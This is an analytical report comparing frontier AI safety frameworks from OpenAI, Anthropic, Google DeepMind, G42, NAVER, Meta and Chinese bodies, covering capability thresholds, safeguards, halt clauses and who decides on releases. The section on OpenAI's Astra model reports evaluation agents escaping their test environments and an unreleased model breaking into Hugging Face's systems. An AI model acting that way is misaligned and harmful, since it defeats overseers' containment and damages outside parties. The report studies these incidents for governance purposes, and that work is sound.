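In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold to its unreleased Astra model. Internal evaluations over a few days showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company concluded from these results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability. The trigger was this uncertainty rather than proof that Astra met the definition. This approach makes OpenAI less likely to miss a danger, but the company may also slow down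 or restrict a model that is still below the threshold.

### How often developers test

METR found commitments on the timing or frequency of evaluation in nine of twelve frameworks, all except those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. But the American schedules have become less exact since 2023.

Anthropic's first policy combined its three-month interval with the fourfold compute rule. The current policy relies on the Risk Reports due every three to six months, and Anthropic has refined how it handles updates between reports when an individual model's risks change.

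OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a December 2023 beta, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. The 2025 version drops the doubling rule and applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not cover.

There is a good argument for this change, since compute was an imperfect guide to danger and Anthropic's experience suggests that a fixed date can lead to poor tests. But a numerical rule lets outsiders identify a late evaluation if the developer discloses its compute. When the trigger is a plausible chance, the developer has to judge how capable a model might be before deciding whether to measure its capability.

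In its 2024 framework, NAVER aimed to evaluate its AI systems every three months, and sooner if their capability had grown sixfold. It proposed the amount of computing as an indicator of capability, since larger systems usually perform better. Some indicator of this kind was necessary because capability has no obvious unit. Test scores, for example, would not always work, because a model that already answers 20% of the questions correctly cannot improve its score sixfold.

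The rule specified when NAVER should test but not which results would be dangerous. NAVER judged that by sorting systems by their purpose and by how much they needed safety guardrails. This probably explains why METR found no capability threshold in NAVER's framework, even though the framework had conditions for halting a deployment.

### Grades that depend on use

NAVER's 2026 framework replaces the sixfold rule with an impact assessment matrix. A reviewer first checks whether the service belongs to a "special domain", an area of high-impact AI as defined by South Korea's AI Basic Act. For other services, the reviewer considers whether the scope of use is broad or narrow. The reviewer also judges whether the likely impact on the people and values NAVER wants to protect is high or low.

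NAVER uses a matrix to give each AI service one of three risk grades. A high-impact service in a special domain is graded "High AI Service Risk" and requires an impact assessment before launch. A low-impact service in a special domain is graded "Notable AI Service Risk", as is a general service with broad use or a high expected impact. A narrow, low-impact service in the general domain is graded "Low AI Service Risk", and NAVER relies more on responding to problems after launch. NAVER includes no compute figure or fixed interval, and the matrix does not define how much impact counts as high.

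The new arrangement can catch risks that the old rule could not. If NAVER moved an unchanged language model from a recipe search into a medical service, training compute would stay the same but the grade could rise. However, if NAVER replaced the model inside a narrow service with a much stronger one, the grade would stay low unless a reviewer recognised that the likely impact had changed. NAVER promises continuing safety evaluations after launch, informed by user feedback, but users of a shopping agent are unlikely to discover that its underlying model can provide information about pathogens.

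TC260 also grades risk by use, based on application scenario, level of intelligence and scale. Version 2.0 introduced the grading, with five levels (low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious), according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards. Version 3.0 keeps the same three factors, and its first appendix covers the principles of grading.

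A draft national standard that TC260 released in July 2026, two months before version 3.0, also has five levels, so the committee has probably kept the scale. According to the business publication China Briefing, the draft bases the grade on the probability of a risk and the severity of its impact, and the strictest applicable level becomes the final grade. An application at the second level for one risk and the fourth for another would presumably receive the fourth.

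The level of intelligence is the factor closest to a capability threshold, but it contributes to an application's grade instead of setting a separate limit for the model. The same model could therefore receive a low grade for drafting a restaurant's menus and a high one for controlling part of a power grid. This suits a regulator who wants to focus on dangerous uses, but it gives a laboratory much less guidance about a model it has just trained and not yet deployed.

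TC260 has also considered compute as a trigger. LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework* describes a proposal, apparently from the 2024 edition, for developers to file records with the authorities once a system's computing and reasoning capacity reaches an unspecified threshold. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, a researcher at a Chinese state institute describes periodic assessments and emergency tests throughout the process, but he does not say how often the assessments take place.

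### Red and yellow lines in the Shanghai framework

Among the Chinese documents, only the Shanghai framework has lines that work much like the American thresholds. Its red line marks a level of risk that the developer should treat as intolerable, and a lower yellow line serves as an early warning. The lines create three zones: green for routine deployment, yellow for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red for suspending development or deployment.

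The analysis behind the lines covers the setting in which a model operates, the person or system that poses the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. By contrast, G42 and OpenAI focus on the capability, and NAVER's 2026 matrix focuses on the setting.

In its July 2025 assessment, Shanghai AI Laboratory placed no model in the red zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed it for persuasion and manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and it called for more detailed threat modelling. A year later, OpenAI also reached a "could not rule out" conclusion about Astra's cyber capability. The laboratory's results cover models from mid-2025 and don't indicate how dangerous current models are, but they show that a laboratory can use the scheme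 to classify real models.

### A worked example with compute

In a hypothetical case, a developer's training compute rises sevenfold in six weeks, then fivefold over the next five months, for a total increase of 35-fold over about 194 days. The case assumes steady proportional growth, no change in algorithmic efficiency, a full round of tests on the first day, and a three-month clock that restarts after each new round.

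NAVER's 2024 rule would require a test around day 39, when compute reached six times its starting level. Compute would then grow by another factor of 5.8, just short of the sixfold increase that would trigger a second test. The rule would still require a second test around day 130, three months after the first.

Anthropic's 2023 policy would require a test around day 30, at four times the original compute. Compute would quadruple again around day 120, almost exactly when the three-month interval expired. OpenAI's 2023 rule would require an evaluation at each doubling, with two in the first six weeks and three during the slower period.

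| Document | Sevenfold rise in six weeks | Fivefold rise over five months | What the document leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVER, 2024 | Test around day 39 | Test around day 130 | Which result would be dangerous |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Test around day 30 | Test around day 120 | Whether the sixfold buffer is large enough |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Tests around days 15 and 30 | Tests around days 55, 120 and 185 | How to convert better algorithms into compute |
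| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No capability threshold crossed by compute alone | A Risk Report within six months of the last | How much extra compute would justify an earlier update |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Evaluation if a new system could plausibly reach a threshold | The same | A date or a compute multiple |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Action if tests reach an alert threshold | The same | How much expected harm is severe |
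| G42, public summary | Evaluation at some point in the model's life | The same | A date or a compute multiple |
| NAVER, 2026 | Nothing from compute alone | The same | How to treat a stronger model outside any service |
| Shanghai framework (stand-in) | A change of zone only if the assessed risk changes | The same | How compute relates to either line |
| TC260, version 3.0 (stand-in) | A higher grade only if intelligence, scenario or scale changes | The same | How much extra compute means a higher level of intelligence |

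Under Anthropic's current policy, the threshold for automated AI research can apply if progress in AI capabilities doubles in speed, but only if automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If the developer in this example had doubled its speed only by buying more chips, this part of the threshold would not apply.

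The outcome would also differ if the developer kept its new model for internal research. The compute rules of 2023 and 2024 would still require tests on the days shown, since they do not depend on a release. OpenAI's current framework requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the Critical level, so its staff would also have reason to test. NAVER's 2026 matrix would not apply, because it is used to grade services and there would be none.

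## What safeguards must a developer apply?

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to add safeguards. A promise of "appropriate measures" is hard to hold a developer to, so we test how specific a commitment is in four steps. First, the developer names a measure, such as a filter on the model's answers. Second, it ties the measure to a threshold or a risk grade. Third, it states a standard the measure must meet, for example that skilled testers cannot get weapons advice past the filter. Fourth, it identifies who checks that the measure meets the standard.

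A specific provision can still be lax. In a passage METR quotes, xAI says it will deploy a system only if the system is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. An outsider could check that figure, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

### G42's deployment and security levels

G42 has two sets of four safeguard levels, which it maps to its capability thresholds. The deployment levels cover misuse of a model through G42's products, on the assumption that nobody has breached the company's systems. The security levels cover theft. The table combines the standards that METR reproduces with the example measures in G42's public summary. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards.

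| Level | Deployment standard | Deployment measures | Security standard | Security measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing new for catastrophic risks | Basic safeguards | Nothing new for catastrophic risks | Open-source release possible |
| 2 | A determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Real-time monitoring, prompt filtering, detection of unusual behaviour | Theft is highly unlikely, even by a state-sponsored group | Access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks |
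| 3 | The model resists sophisticated jailbreaks and other misuse | Red-teaming, phased rollouts, adversarial testing | The weights and key algorithmic secrets are safe from concerted, state-backed theft | Encryption, access that needs several people's approval, zero-trust architecture |
| 4 | The model resists concerted, state-backed jailbreaks and other misuse | "Maximum safety protocols" | The weights are safe from concerted, state-backed theft | "Maximum security measures" |

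Level 1 is for models with minimal hazardous capabilities. Deployment level 2 is the most detailed and covers far more harms than G42's thresholds do. It includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones, and G42 also wants it to prevent misinformation campaigns, fraud material and illicit images. The definitions of levels 3 and 4 list no harms and describe only the strength of the attack. The "determined actor" of level 2 is hard to distinguish from the "sophisticated attempts" of level 3 because the definitions don't specify a number of testers, hours or failed attempts.

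The upper security levels are even harder to tell apart. Levels 3 and 4 have almost the same standard, though level 3 is slightly broader because it includes algorithmic secrets. An engineer moving a model from level 3 to level 4 could not tell from the definitions or the summary what to add.

G42 is clearer about who checks its safeguards. Aletihad, an Emirati newspaper, reports that the company will carry out internal governance audits and undergo annual external reviews. The reviewers would still have to decide what counts as a sophisticated attack. G42 also planned to introduce the safeguards in phases, with basic security protocols and capability definitions in the first six months and larger-scale safeguards and red-teaming in the next six, so in February 2025 its levels included some protections it had yet to build.

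### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind choose safeguards

For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen for dangerous content), bug bounties (rewards for people who report weaknesses) and exemptions for trusted users. The classifiers must be at least as robust as the first set Anthropic deployed. This is a concrete minimum, but checking it requires access to the old system or published results from it.

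For models that could help create novel weapons, Anthropic plans to apply the same protections to a wider range of uses. It recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights.

Anthropic's planned safeguards for automated AI research are more concrete. The company intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also wants its own testers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, a goal that is easier to measure than anything in G42's definitions.

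Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed required controls. Anthropic found these lists too rigid for future models and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. It acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. Outside checks are limited. Roughly once a year, a third party will review whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the safeguards work. Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions. It must also arrange an external review, which may stay private, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at the company, requests one.

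Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, staff identify safeguards for each plausible route to severe harm, decide how to measure their effectiveness and set a pass mark. OpenAI therefore promises to complete the third step of the test for each deployment rather than in the framework. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the result. When OpenAI announced this version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

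OpenAI published much more exact rules on November 18, 2026. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes separate rules for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI trains models in an environment without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI has a mechanism to stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Both the measure and the standard are clear, but they depend on the stage of work rather than a capability threshold.

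Google DeepMind uses one process for all its misuse thresholds. Staff develop safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. The safeguards "may include" monitoring, user verification and further safety training. If the model has reached a critical threshold, staff also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind releases the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the assessment. The framework does not identify this body, and the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin.

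The process can lead a developer to act before a model reaches a critical threshold. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyberattack but not the critical threshold. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and introducing safeguards sooner.

### Safeguards that depend on the service

NAVER expects every AI service to have some safety measures, and the risk grade mainly determines how much work comes before launch. The framework describes few of these measures. NAVER will notify users if AI-generated content is hard to distinguish from real content and could mislead or harm them, and it provides channels for reporting problems. It also tests whether a service works as intended and whether its output is harmful or inaccurate, then decides whether the service meets NAVER's "safety standards", which the framework does not set out.

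NAVER is clearer than Google DeepMind about who reviews safety, but says much less about what the reviewers require. Its AI Safety Center, created in March 2026, helps service teams with safety while remaining independent of them, and independent outside experts advise NAVER on safety evaluations.

The two Chinese stand-in documents that grade risk also link it to safeguards. TC260 grades applications, so safeguards based on its grades would depend on how a model is used as well as on the model itself. Its text is guidance, so any checks on the safeguards depend on developers and regulators.

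The Shanghai framework's yellow zone clearly links a threshold to a response, but "stronger safeguards" is no more specific than what G42 sets out for its upper levels. The response could still have large effects. Most of the models in the 2025 assessment were past the yellow line for persuasion, so a developer who followed the framework would have had to control their release, which would be difficult for a company that publishes its weights.

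### Protecting model weights

METR found provisions on weight security in all twelve frameworks except NAVER's. NAVER's 2026 text does not mention model weights either, partly because it focuses on services. When NAVER builds a service on another company's model, that company may hold the weights. But NAVER also uses its own models, and someone who stole one could run it without the notices, tests or reporting channels that NAVER attaches to the service.

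The table compares the other provisions, using the 2026 texts for Anthropic and Google DeepMind and METR's quotations for the rest. G42's measures come from its summary.

| Developer | When the provision applies | Protection against what? | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42, level 2 | Capabilities that require controlled access | State-sponsored, criminal and terrorist groups | Access controls, simulated attacks |
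| G42, level 3 | Model approaches capabilities that could help state programmes | Concerted, state-backed theft | Encryption, approval by several people |
| Google DeepMind, level 2+ | Thresholds for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | Background checks, insider-risk teams, incident response at all hours |
| Anthropic | Threshold for known chemical and biological weapons | The threats its current ASL-3 protections cover, at least | "Noteworthy security controls" |
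| OpenAI | High capability | The threats its security staff identify | Access management, layered defences, audits |
| Microsoft | High risk | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | Encrypted weights, restricted access |
| Amazon | Critical threshold, in addition to existing security | Unauthorised access to weights or safeguards | Encrypted data, hardware security tokens |
| Meta, 2025 | Critical risk | Hacking and theft | Access for a small number of experts |
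| xAI | Already in place | A motivated non-state attacker | Limits on copying the model's reasoning at scale |
| NVIDIA | Frontier-level capabilities before release | Access by non-essential staff | Access for essential personnel only |
| Magic | Evidence of proficiency in a covered threat | Non-state attackers, and eventually states | Separate access rights, strong authentication |
| Cohere | No threshold | General cyber risks, including insiders | Multifactor authentication, access only when needed |

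G42's wording is the most ambitious, since even its second level covers state-sponsored thieves. The American texts suggest this would be difficult to achieve. Anthropic plans "moonshot" research into protecting weights from the world's best-resourced attackers. Microsoft writes that security practices need further work before they can protect models at its critical level. Meta's 2025 text promises protection only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". G42 is probably describing a goal, especially at level 4, where neither the definition nor the summary names a measure.

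Google DeepMind promises less but explains its choices better. Its security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research institute, on which a higher level protects against more capable attackers. Version 3.1 raised the recommendation for misuse thresholds from level 2 to "2+" and listed possible extra measures. The company also explains why it goes no higher. For cyberattacks, it expects that defenders could use automation too and that society could adapt after a theft, so it thinks higher security would not justify the harm to innovation. It recommends level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research, but only as something the whole field must adopt.

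In May 2025, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard. It argued that the relevant weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible. G42 words its promise broadly and doesn't mention any limits.

### When the weights are public

If a developer intends to publish a model's weights, security provisions can protect them only until release. Most deployment safeguards also stop working once the weights are public. The important safeguard is therefore the decision about which models to publish.

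G42 ties this decision to its security levels, so a model that needs level 2 should presumably stay closed. The result depends on how carefully G42 assigns the levels. According to METR, G42 assumes a model is below a threshold if it performs worse on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that is definitely below that threshold. This saves work on weak models, but a model with a low general score could have been trained on specialised data that the benchmarks don't cover.

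Google DeepMind leaves more room for judgement, because it may accept weaker security than it recommends if it decides the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. OpenAI treats the release of weights as a significant change that can require a new assessment. It also tests what attackers could achieve by fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own data).

That test is essential because nobody can recall a published model. Suppose a model falls just short of a biological threshold today, and a new software tool lifts it over the threshold six months later. A developer that offers the model only through its own servers can add a filter or withdraw it, but one that has published the weights can do neither for the copies already in circulation. For similar reasons, OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A useful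 framework for Chinese companies that publish their weights, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, would therefore have to require tests of altered versions and a margin of safety before release.

### Conditions for stopping

Some developers promise to halt deployment or development if the required safeguards are not ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. G42's framework has both, while NAVER's 2024 text has only those for deployment.

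G42 must restrict deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary deployment level, and "further capabilities development of the model must be paused" if it cannot achieve the necessary security level. The different responses make sense because keeping a model away from users prevents them from misusing it but does not stop a thief from taking the weights. However, "restricted" is weaker than "stopped", so G42 could comply by offering the model to fewer customers.

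NAVER wrote in 2024 that it should deploy systems only if their safeguards had proven effective. It added that "in theory" some systems with special purposes would need guardrails, "in which case AI systems should not be deployed". NAVER probably meant that deployment should wait until the guardrails worked, although the literal wording bans such systems even with good guardrails. Its 2026 framework has no explicit halt clause, though one can infer that a service that failed its safety evaluation would not launch.

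Among the American developers, Microsoft sets the clearest condition. If it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk, it will pause development and deployment until it can. Amazon promises not to deploy a model whose risks it cannot sufficiently mitigate but, according to METR, does not promise to stop developing it.

Meta's 2025 framework requires it to stop development at the critical level, but that level applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat scenario. If a competitor's model could already do the same, Meta could argue that its own did not qualify. Meta also pauses to investigate whether other barriers would prevent the catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds new threat scenarios to the framework and reassesses the model, which may then receive a lower level. This process can correct a flawed threshold, but it also lets Meta change a threshold after its model has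 crossed it.

Google DeepMind sets conditions under which the risk is acceptable, which implies a halt if a model does not meet them. Version 3.0 introduced these conditions with "if, for example". Version 3.1 drops "for example", which makes the list firmer. But it also specifies that a model past a misuse threshold does not need deployment safeguards for internal use. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff.

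### Anthropic's change of pledge

Anthropic made the clearest retreat. Its 2025 policy described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes a commitment to pause. According to passages METR quotes, if Anthropic could not meet its ASL-3 standards or find equivalent interim measures, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of comparable or stronger models until its security was sufficient.

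The current policy limits the commitment to delay to two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
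- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. It will then delay as needed until it matches their overall reduction of risk.

Neither situation covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either one applies. It would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but has not promised to.

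Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

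The argument is reasonable if a pause would only hand the lead to someone worse. But an unconditional pledge can also influence competitors and governments, and it loses much of that influence once it depends on what competitors do. The unconditional pledge was also easier for outsiders to check, because they could ask whether Anthropic's safeguards were ready without knowing the state of every other company's models.

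### OpenAI's pledge and the Astra model

*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. But the framework has a strict rule for Critical capability, quoted by METR, which requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

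OpenAI had to apply that rule to Astra in August 2026. After concluding that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, it halted further Astra work that fell short of its new controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*. OpenAI also had reason to act because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. During the three-week period that included this break-in, OpenAI's evaluation agents escaped their test environments at least three times. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests.

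OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that this pause lasted two weeks, while the largest planned run stayed on hold and smaller ones continued. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

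The framework therefore led to a presumably expensive delay. It is less clear whether OpenAI fully followed the halt clause, because it continued some work on Astra, which the clause allows only once the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on August 18, two weeks before it designated Astra as Critical.

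### Exceptions for competitors

The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all let a competitor's behaviour affect the developer's own obligations. Google DeepMind explains most directly that if an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards, releasing another probably adds little risk, since an attacker could already use the existing one.

This argument works better for misuse than for misalignment. A second model that explains how to make a known weapon may add little risk, but one that might sabotage its developer is a separate danger. Google DeepMind seems to recognise this difference, as it lists other public models as a factor in deciding whether deployment safeguards are adequate for misuse, but not for automated research or misalignment. Even for misuse, the argument becomes dangerous if every company uses it, because each release makes the next one easier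 to justify.

G42's halt clause has no exception for competitors, and neither does Microsoft's. This makes the Emirati company's promise firmer than those of three of the leading American developers and Meta. However, G42 may be giving up less by making it. Its rule for comparing its models with weaker or stronger outside models suggests that it expects many of its own to trail the frontier, and a company in that position will seldom have to choose between pausing and losing a lead.

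## Who inside the company decides?

A promise to halt has little force unless someone in the company can invoke it when a release date is near and customers are waiting. Four roles matter. Evaluators test the model and report what it can do. Advisers read the results and recommend what to do. A decision-maker approves, delays or refuses the release. Someone above or outside management may have the power to review and overrule that decision.

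One person can hold several of these roles. If the head of a product team runs the tests, interprets them and approves the launch, everyone who sees a worrying result has a stake in the launch date.

The table shows who holds each role. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and most of the Chinese companies rely on the Future of Life Institute's assessment of July 2026. A dash means the documents do not assign the role to anyone.

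| Developer | Who evaluates? | Who advises? | Who decides? | Who can review or overrule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | – | – | – | Frontier AI Governance Board oversees compliance; no stated veto |
| NAVER, 2024 | – | Future AI Center; risk management working group | Board or its risk management committee | – |
| NAVER, 2026 | Service teams, guided by the AI Safety Center | AI Safety Center; working group; outside experts | Board, through its Risk Management Committee | – |
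| Anthropic | Internal specialists | Other staff and, usually, trusted outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval is necessary in one case |
| OpenAI | Preparedness team | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Board's Safety and Security Committee, which can reverse decisions |
| Google DeepMind | – | – | An unnamed "governance function" | – |
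| Meta | Director of Alignment and Risk | Research and product teams; other reviewers as needed | Chief AI Officer | Board oversees compliance; no stated power over releases |
| xAI | – | – | – | – |
| Z.ai | Evaluation and safety teams | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen team and group security team | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | – |
| ByteDance | Alignment and preparedness department | – | – | – |

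### G42's Frontier AI Governance Board

G42 (2025) named four members of its Frontier AI Governance Board. Andrew Jackson is the company's Chief Responsible AI Officer, and Adele O'Herlihy is its Head of Responsible AI. Martin Edelman is the General Counsel, and Alexander Trafton heads technology risk. The board's work covers incident response, safety protocols and whether models comply with the framework. In its public summary, G42 also lists regular evaluations, investigations of non-compliance and records of design decisions.

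Neither text gives the board the power to refuse a release. If a model approaches a threshold, G42 plans to add safeguards, modify the system's behaviour or limit deployment. The board would be the natural body to choose among these, but the group's chief executive, Peng Xiao, could equally make the final decision.

G42 describes its governance mechanisms as "independent", but all four board members are company officers. Jackson is also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that developed the Arabic language model Jais and houses the group's safety evaluation suite. He helps lead the oversight of safety tests while running the business that produces them. Judging by their titles, O'Herlihy presumably works under Jackson and might find it difficult to vote against him. Edelman and Trafton have no obvious responsibility for products, so the board may be able to question a product team.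 It is less likely to resist the group's top management, since G42 mentions no outside members, fixed terms or protection against dismissal. The annual external reviews could expose a bad decision, but probably only after the release.

### NAVER's committees

NAVER's 2024 framework gave three bodies a role. The Future AI Center brought teams together to discuss risks, a risk management working group chose which issues to take to the board, and the board or its risk management committee made the final decision. The working group could not refuse a release, but it had considerable influence because a risk it did not pass on might never reach the directors.

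The 2026 framework keeps the board at the top and reorganises the layers below. Service teams carry out the safety work as they plan and run their products. The middle layer includes the AI Safety Center, which guides and trains those teams, and a working group under the Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer. NAVER placed the Center under the same officer, so its staff apparently do not report to the managers whose services they review. The Center and the service teams work together through CHEC 2.0, a consultation process that runs from a service's planning until after its launch. An earlier version, published in 2022, covered only ethics.

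The Center has an advisory role, and the board makes the decisions. On paper this is stronger than G42's arrangement, because NAVER clearly names a final decision-maker and places it above the executives. However, NAVER does not explain which matters must go to the board. The directors cannot realistically examine every new search feature, so most decisions probably stay with the service teams.

The framework does not require a service team to delay a launch when the Center objects, and it does not automatically send the dispute to the board. If the Center's staff found that a medical chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous doses, and the service team still wanted to launch it with a warning label, the Center could probably raise the matter through the working group, but the team might launch it first.

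### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Anthropic describes its procedure in the most detail. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), internal specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead.

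After approving the report, they promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal feedback. Under the previous policy, according to a late 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, decisions went to the board and the trust before the company moved forward. The current procedure no longer guarantees the board and the trust that chance to object in advance.

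An important exception is that the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies a decision largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk competitors already create. This gives each a veto over the argument that executives would find most tempting in a race. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a "major role". If the chief executive and the officer do, they can also decide whether the veto applies.

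The trust is more independent than G42's board. Anthropic (2026) describes its trustees as independent of management and investors, and they hold no equity in the company. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic, they have also had the right to receive regular briefings and to approve the choice of external reviewers. But outside the one exception, the policy gives them no vote on a release.

### OpenAI's advisers and Google DeepMind's unnamed body

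At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews threat models, test results and safeguards, then recommends what the company should do. Leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives information about these decisions and may reverse them or order a different course.

The group reviewed the evidence on GPT-5's reasoning version, GPT-5-Thinking, and concluded that the model had reached the High threshold. That conclusion meant OpenAI had to have sufficient safeguards in place before deployment, and its Preparedness team compiled a report on them after extensive testing by outsiders. The case does not show what happens when leadership disagrees with the group.

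The Future of Life Institute recommends removing leadership's power to override the group. Executives face the strongest commercial pressure, and they could reject a warning when it is most needed. But a binding recommendation would make the advisers the decision-makers, and as employees they would still face pressure from the same executives. OpenAI could instead require the board committee's consent whenever leadership rejects the group's advice, much as Anthropic requires extra approval for decisions based on competitors' behaviour.

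OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also makes the directors of OpenAI Ireland responsible for overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes. They could conceivably object to a model that the American leadership had approved, but the framework sets out no procedure for resolving such a disagreement.

Google DeepMind has become less specific about who decides. According to the Future of Life Institute, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) named three bodies that could review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.1 names none of them, and the institute could not identify any body able to halt deployment independently of executive leadership. Google DeepMind may well have one, since the councils could still exist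 and do the same work, but outsiders cannot tell whether a release had the right approval unless they know whose approval it needed.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026 is much clearer about who decides. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model, but deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. The weakness is that the director, who runs the risk assessment, works under the Chief AI Officer. xAI assigns "risk owners" to deal with particular risks but does not say who decides whether to deploy.

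Ordinary staff can also act as a check if they know enough to object. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and at least one director receives any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's employees can read summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, within confidentiality limits, so they may notice if leadership ignores one. Meta allows anonymous complaints and promises protection from retaliation. But the complaints go to its internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so an employee who thought a release had broken the rules would be complaining partly to the people who had approved it.

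### What Chinese developers have disclosed

Public information about the Chinese companies mostly concerns the people who test models and build safeguards. Z.ai has disclosed the most, because it answered the Future of Life Institute's surveys. In late 2025 it reported 20 to 30 technical employees across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, but preferred not to disclose the teams' mission. In 2026 it described a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers. The earlier figure included the post-training team, so the lower number does not necessarily mean Z.ai cut its safety staff.

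Z.ai also told the institute in 2025 that it had a written policy of notifying a regulator if testing showed that a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. In its published answers, Z.ai does not say who at the company judges whether a model has exceeded the threshold, or whether that judgement would also stop a release.

Alibaba has separate Qwen and security teams. The security team could provide a useful second opinion if it can reject the Qwen team's conclusions. If it only protects finished products, the developers are effectively checking their own model. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered the institute's 2026 survey.

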